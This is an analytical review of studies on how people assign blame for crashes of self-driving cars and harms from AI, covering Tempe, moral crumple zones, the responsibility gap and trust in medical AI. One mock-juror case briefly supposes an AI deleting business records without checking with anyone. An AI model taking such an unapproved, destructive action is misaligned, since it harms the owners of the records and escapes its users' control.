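All five differences are statistically significant and in the same direction, but their sizes vary widely. The smaller difference in Study 3 may be due to its unusual dilemmas, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. But the largest study also found a difference of less than 3 points out of 100. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people blame the human somewhat more, but not that the difference is large.

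Sharing the car with a human also reduced the blame the machine received. In the first study, a machine that drove towards the pedestrian received a blame score of 57 when its secondary driver was a human and 68 when it was another machine, although the drivers did the same things in both cases. In the second study, a machine with a human secondary driver scored 60, compared with 76 for a machine driving alone.

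Participants may have assumed that one company had built both machines in the all-machine car. They would then have had good reason to blame that company more, because it was responsible for two mistakes rather than one. The difference in blame therefore need not mean that people are lenient towards machines with human partners.

A belief that machines are less capable than humans cannot explain why people blame the machine less. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the same research, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, whether they gave the ratings before or after reading about the crash.

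Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that federal law should set safety standards for these cars instead. The Florida verdict only partly supports this concern. The jury did assign Tesla a smaller share of the fault than the first study would suggest. In that study, the machine's estimated rating was about 60 and the human's about 77, which would give the machine 60 ÷ (60 + 77), or 44% of the total. But the Florida driver had bent down to look for a phone, unlike the human in the experiment, and the jury was not lenient with Tesla overall, since it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

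### When each of them drives alone

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) appears to contradict these results. In its two studies, either an automated vehicle or a human driver made a mistake in situations of varying difficulty. The difficulty affected how much people blamed each. Some situations could be harder for a machine and others for a human, but people blamed the automated vehicle more regardless. People also blamed the automated vehicle more in most of the simulated accidents in Zhang and colleagues' research.

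Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a human driving one car with a machine driving another. Awad and Levine compared a human and a machine driving the same car. If people shift blame from the machine to the human when there is a human in the car to blame, a machine can get more blame than a human when each drives alone and less when they drive together. The fall from 76 to 60 in Awad and Levine's second study is a direct example of this shift.

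Mei and colleagues describe the same pattern in the wider literature on driving. Their own survey roughly fits it, since respondents blamed the human more than the AI only when the human was supervising an AI trainee, but the supervisor's role could explain that result. Role is less likely to explain Awad and Levine's result, because people blamed the human more whether the human was the primary driver or was supposed to step in.

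A preference for holding a person responsible would explain both findings. People may look first for a human who could have prevented the death, and fully blame the machine or its manufacturer only if they can't find one. This would fit the idea that people distrust autonomous systems because they can't see who would answer for a failure. But this interpretation is about blame after a crash, and Awad and Levine's ratings do not show whether participants would have been more willing to ride in the car if a human could take the blame.

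### Applying a model of blame to Tempe

The Path Model of Blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, is a more detailed account of how people decide whom to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study harm from AI. According to the model, people first consider whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If so, their reasons matter. If not, blame depends on whether they had a duty to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

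Nobody in Tempe intended to kill Herzberg, so duty and capacity matter most.

| | Contribution to the death | Duty to prevent it | Capacity to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Did not watch the road or brake in time | Uber required her to watch the road and take over in an emergency | 2 to 4 seconds if she had been watching, but only about 1 second once she looked up |
| Uber | Switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second supervisor and rarely checked on the one who remained | It was testing an unfinished system on public roads | Months in which to change any of these decisions |
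| The software | Kept driving towards Herzberg | Software arguably has no duties | Detected her 5.6 seconds ahead but could not predict her path |
| Herzberg | Crossed away from a crosswalk | Arizona law prohibited crossing there | Could have waited or used the crosswalk, though drugs may have affected her judgment |

Vasquez's capacity to avoid the collision depends on which moment one considers. One second before the impact, it was too late. But she had lost her chance because she had looked down, and most people would probably blame her for that earlier choice.

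The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to Uber, which made its choices even earlier and under no time pressure. Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, because its supervisors sometimes encountered such crossings and it trained supervisors to deal with them. Yet its software could not predict that someone would cross there unless it had first recognised the person as a pedestrian.

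Under this model, therefore, both Vasquez and Uber can be blamed. The model gives no way to divide the blame between them, because a few seconds of inattention and months of poor management can't be measured on the same scale. It also doesn't fully explain how participants in the experiments rated machines. If software has no duties, people should hardly blame it, but participants gave a machine driving alone 76 out of 100. They may have been thinking of the manufacturer, since the researchers combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company.

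### Less control, less blame

People seem to take a human's lack of control into account. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a finding by Zhai and colleagues that people held the human less responsible for a crash at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought the human had less ability to control the car. Perceived control here refers to the control of the person in the car, not that of the respondent judging the crash.

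The finding fits Malle's model, in which people with less capacity to prevent a harm deserve less blame. But a person's duties usually shrink with their control. A driver who must watch the road constantly at Level 2 has nothing to do at Level 5. Respondents might therefore excuse someone in a Level 5 car because that person could not have prevented the crash, or because they had no duty to prevent it.

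Researchers could separate the effects of control and duty on blame by describing two passengers in self-driving cars that crash. One has a working emergency brake but no duty to watch the road. The other has agreed to watch the road but does not know that their emergency brake is broken. If control matters more than duty, participants should blame the first passenger more.

People may hold a car's occupants partly responsible for a crash even when the occupants have no direct control. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a study in which people assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated vehicles, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. Awad and colleagues also found some blame for passengers in a fully automated car, and suggest that people may see them as accepting some responsibility by getting in.

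However, participants also put some blame on the car and its manufacturer when a human was driving an ordinary car, so people do not reserve this kind of blame for humans. Some of it may come from participants' reluctance to choose zero on a scale.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it.

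Tempe seems to fit Elish's idea only partly. The supervisor, Vasquez, faced criminal charges and the company did not, but the idea requires the human to get not only most of the blame but also more than their limited control would justify. Vasquez would have had enough time to prevent the crash if she had been watching. Uber also faced consequences, since it settled with the family and lost its Arizona testing programme.

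Awad and Levine's experiments support part of Elish's idea. People blamed the human more than the machine for similar failures, and blamed the machine less when a human was there. But the human in these crashes had as much opportunity to avoid the pedestrian as the machine did, so the experiments don't show that people blame a human who could have done almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues see a similarity between Elish's idea and their own finding that blame can move from an AI to its user or even the victim.

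Zhai and colleagues found that people held the human less responsible as automation increased. This counts against a strong version of the moral crumple zone, in which people blame the nearest human regardless of control. A weaker version could still be true, because people might reduce the blame by less than the loss of control warrants. To show this, researchers would need a standard for how much blame is fair, which the experiments don't provide.

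A simpler test would vary how much time the human had to react. Every participant could read about an attentive supervisor who fails to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian, with ten seconds' warning in some versions and half a second in others. Hardly anyone can notice a danger, understand it and brake in half a second. If people blamed both supervisors about equally, that would be strong evidence for the moral crumple zone.

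### Did the supervisor accept a duty to watch?

One could reply to Elish that supervisors know what they have agreed to do. The prosecutor in Tempe told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. On this view, her limited role in driving does not excuse her. Uber employed her because the software might fail, and she had completed three weeks of training.

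People can accept a duty they are bad at carrying out. The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring automation and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its supervisor less reliable. Investigators call this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

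Complacency excuses some lapses better than others. A supervisor may be unable to keep their attention from drifting after an hour of uneventful driving. Looking at a phone is more of a choice, whichever phone it was. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The reply is therefore fairly strong against the claim that she was only a scapegoat, but it would be much weaker in the case of a supervisor who was watching the road and reacted too late.

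It also does little to excuse Uber, because if people predictably struggle to monitor a machine, a company that relies on them to do so has a duty to help. After the crash, Uber introduced measures that had all been possible before Herzberg died. It put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that detect when the person monitoring the car looks away from the road for several seconds, then alert that person and notify a manager.

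Unlike Vasquez, Tesla drivers are customers rather than trained employees, and their beliefs about the system may come from its advertising. IT之家 reports that the judge in the California fire engine case found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. A driver who sincerely believes that the car needs no supervision has not knowingly accepted the same duty to watch as Vasquez, and the company that encouraged the belief deserves some of the blame for the driver's inattention.

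## Ambulance crews and mock jurors: who answers for a machine's error

After the crashes in Tempe and Florida, investigators and courts could identify careless people and companies. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn will also cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. If the public shares that worry, it might explain part of the trust gap. But ambulance crews and mock jurors mostly hold someone responsible, often a person with little control over the machine.

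### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. Matthias argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, in ways that its makers cannot predict and its operators cannot correct in time. It is therefore unfair to hold either group responsible, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

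Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon chooses to bomb surrendering soldiers. Its programmers may have warned that it could pick the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it into battle did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

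The main reply is that designers, owners and supervisors remain answerable because they chose to build or use a machine they knew they could not fully predict. People can be careless about a risk without foreseeing the exact accident. Nguyen and colleagues describe two legal versions of this reply. If the law treats an AI system like an employee, the company that deploys it bears the AI's whole share of liability, as employers answer for employees who make their own decisions. If the law treats it like a product, the manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody proves negligence, since it can insure against accidents and spread the cost among its customers. The European Union takes the product approach for AI released after 9 December 2026.

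The reply works well for liability, because a legislature can decide who pays, but less well for blame. A company may have to pay for an accident that no reasonable care could have prevented, but it does not deserve moral criticism for it. Matthias and Sparrow are therefore right that some accidents could leave nobody to blame. But the same can happen with ordinary machines, as when a well-made and well-maintained brake fails, and people still ride in cars. This gap in responsibility is a stronger objection to autonomous weapons if Sparrow is right that somebody must answer for every death in war, a rule with no obvious equivalent in road safety.

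### Whom ambulance crews hold responsible

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 fire service personnel at one station in Himeji, Japan. They asked respondents to imagine a near future in which autonomous vehicles are common and an ambulance crew does not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Respondents rated this ambulance on seven-point scales, first for ordinary driving and then for emergencies. For emergencies, they trusted it less, were less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and thought it would do less for safety. All four differences were statistically significant.

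Respondents also chose the party most responsible for a crash and rated its share of the responsibility out of 10. The average shares in the table come only from the 30 people who named the same party both times.

| Most responsible party | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving | Average share, ordinary | Average share, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard crew | 21 people | 19 people | 8.4 | 8.6 |
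| Automated system or its manufacturer | 8 people | 9 people | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Fire department | 5 people | 6 people | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Of those 30 people, 26 also assigned the same share of responsibility in both conditions. Trust changed while judgments of responsibility hardly did, which suggests that the two can change independently. If trust depended mainly on knowing who would answer for a crash, it should have stayed about as steady as those judgments.

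The written comments suggest why it fell. Ten people mentioned the difficulties of emergency driving, such as other road users' unpredictable behaviour, and nine doubted that the system could do the job. Only four mentioned unclear responsibility or its relationship to control. But the comments were optional, and one researcher classified them all.

Responsibility could still lower trust in both of the survey's conditions, even though it stayed constant and so cannot explain a change between them. One respondent refused to use the automation if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened while it was on. Passengers may find it reassuring that the crew would answer for a crash, but the respondents were the crew members who would have to do so. Blame cannot be the only worry, though. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a 2018 study by Winter and colleagues in which people were less willing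 to ride as patients in an autonomous ambulance than in a conventional one.

A survey of one station is weak evidence of what fire service personnel think elsewhere in Japan. Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample of Japanese fire service personnel, the true share who would name the crew in ordinary driving could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. They were not a random sample, and colleagues who share training, rules and managers probably think alike. Yamaguchi also works for the Himeji Fire Bureau, which might have made some respondents reluctant to name the fire department.

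The answers may have been less consistent than they appeared, because everyone considered ordinary driving first and some people may have repeated their answer for emergencies. The questionnaire did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened. Respondents who named the crew may have assumed that it was supposed to watch the road, in which case blaming it would be reasonable. If the crew could not have intervened, blaming it would be an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

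### Where mock jurors moved the AI's fault

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 American graduates online, none with a stake in the outcome, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI, which produces content such as text or audio, played a part in a $100,000 loss. The researchers taught them to look for three things before finding fault: a lack of reasonable care, harm that would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm that someone could have foreseen.

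The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law turns fault into compensation and divided the fault a final time, while a calculator showed the financial effect of their answers.

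Of the 190 participants who passed both attention checks, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business records without checking with anyone, and did not separately blame the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." Another thought the AI was less at fault because "it is up to the deployer to teach it." How much fault participants assigned to the AI in the cases was at most weakly related to whether they thought the AI they used every day could plan or feel.

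Three participants' answers show what can happen to the AI's share of the fault when a court excludes the AI. In their case, an author emailed an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The AI company used the novel to train the system. Other users then extracted long passages and posted them online, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. All three participants at first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

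The table shows how they divided the fault without the AI. The dollar amounts follow from two common legal rules that the researchers used as a baseline: the court deducts the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only its own share.

| Juror | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author receives | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
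| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C gave more to the author and the editor and even reduced the company's share. This left the author with $75,000, which was $15,000 less than under juror A's division and the same as under a responsibility gap, where the AI kept its 15% and nobody paid it.

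Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the judgments that passed the attention check. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share of the fault moved to the victim, the user or both, though the company could have taken it. Much of this was like juror B's scaling, a reasonable way to divide a missing share and one that American courts often use. The shift went further, as juror C's did, in 26 of the 95 judgments where the comparison was possible (27%).

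Even the lower figure may overstate how often excluding the AI made people blame the victim or user more. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their answers. The researchers had also written two of the four cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. By their percentages, about 25 of the 97 judgments came from those cases, where participants had a good reason not to pass the AI's fault to the company.

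The experiment could not have found a responsibility gap, because participants had to assign shares of fault that added up to 100% and could not answer that no one was at fault. About two-thirds of them gave the AI no share in either of their cases, which is some evidence that people do not usually hold the machine responsible. But in every case, humans had made questionable decisions, whereas Matthias was most concerned about cases where nobody had.

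In the final phase, most participants kept their earlier findings even when a small change would have greatly altered the payment. Under one rule, a victim with 49% of the fault receives $51,000 of a $100,000 loss, and a victim with 50% receives nothing. Under rules with such a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

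Nguyen and colleagues therefore think lawmakers could safely let victims collect all the compensation they are owed from any careless company or user. Under that rule, the author in juror C's case could collect the full $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The rule would not restore the $15,000 the author lost by taking on more of the fault.

### Does accountability raise trust?

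Nguyen and colleagues did not ask whether their participants would trust AI more if someone had to answer for it. Researchers sometimes infer responsibility from trust when they lack such data. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant later caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

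The mistake still reduced trust in the adviser. Without AI, average trust was 85 out of 100 when the adviser made no mistake and 64 when they made one. When the adviser used the AI to check the schedule, the figures were 83 and 67. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though it had caught the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still held the adviser responsible.

But they acknowledge that they never asked who was responsible. Participants may just have thought the adviser less competent after seeing the mistake. Someone can distrust a learner driver and still hold the instructor responsible for a crash. The AI also never made a mistake, so participants had no reason to trust it less.

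The same team repeated the experiment in a medical setting, where 166 people imagined being patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) again found that an expert's errors reduced trust in the expert but had little effect on trust in the AI. The second experiment makes the finding about trust more credible, but it still did not measure responsibility.

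A direct test has to vary who is answerable and then measure trust. Liu, Du and Li (2021) came close in *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*. Their 1,524 participants read about a fatal crash, resembling the one in Tempe, that a distracted driver and a faulty automated system had jointly caused. Participants chose one of five ways to divide the liability, ranging from all on the driver to all on the manufacturer. The researchers then told each participant that one of the five divisions, selected at random, had been imposed, and asked about their trust in automated vehicles and intention to buy one.

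Slightly more than half of respondents thought the driver should bear most or all of the liability. People responded less favourably when liability was divided between driver and manufacturer differently from how they wanted, especially when too much fell on the driver. Who must pay therefore seems to matter to trust, but people do not simply trust the vehicles more whenever the manufacturer pays.

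The comparison is only partly random, however, because it also depends on how each person wanted liability divided. Only people who wanted the manufacturer to bear at least some liability could see the driver given more than they wanted, and these people may have trusted automated vehicles less from the start. Comparing average trust across the five randomly assigned divisions would avoid this problem.

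Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, report a Chinese survey with the same design and the same number of respondents, so it may well use the same data. When the authorities put more liability on the driver than respondents wanted, respondents were less willing to buy an automated vehicle, partly because they trusted it less. Putting less on the driver than they wanted had no significant effect. Self-interest may explain this, since anyone who buys such a car could become the driver who has to pay. A passenger or pedestrian might respond differently.

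Somebody was liable in every version of the crash, so these results cannot show how much trust people lose when nobody is. In a Danish survey about hospitals, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between AI systems that differed in six ways, including whether the physician or the system was responsible for the decision. This comes closer to the missing comparison because, if a system cannot answer for anything, making it responsible leaves nobody answerable.

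Responsibility had the greatest influence on people's choices, accounting for 46.8% of the total weight, compared with 27.3% for whether the decision could be explained and 6.6% for how well the system performed. But the survey measured preference rather than trust. "Physician responsible for decision" could also mean that the physician makes the decision, so the result may partly reflect a wish for a human operator to be in control.

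Performance probably counted for so little because every system was at least as good as a physician. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, included worse systems and got a very different result. They asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that people would choose it.

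| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator | No approval | 11.1 points |
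| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 points |

Trust in the diagnosis followed almost the same pattern, so oversight appears to raise trust, though accountability is less clearly the reason. A clinician could answer for a mistake, but could also correct it or explain the diagnosis. FDA approval separates these explanations a little better, because a regulator cannot step in during a visit. But approval also suggests that the AI works, and it does not settle who would pay if the diagnosis were wrong.

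Patients connect accountability with trust. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Norwegian patients wanted a second opinion from a health professional partly because a human is easier to hold accountable than a machine. A review, *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or health professionals would be responsible for an AI's mistake, and that this uncertainty made them distrust AI. Patients' explanations of their own attitudes may be wrong, but they address the link between accountability and trust, which the experiments mostly don't test.

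Making professionals answer for a machine may reassure patients but worry the professionals. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a physician to be responsible for every decision. Physicians accepted this, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or how they work. One physician wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought it unlikely that they would.
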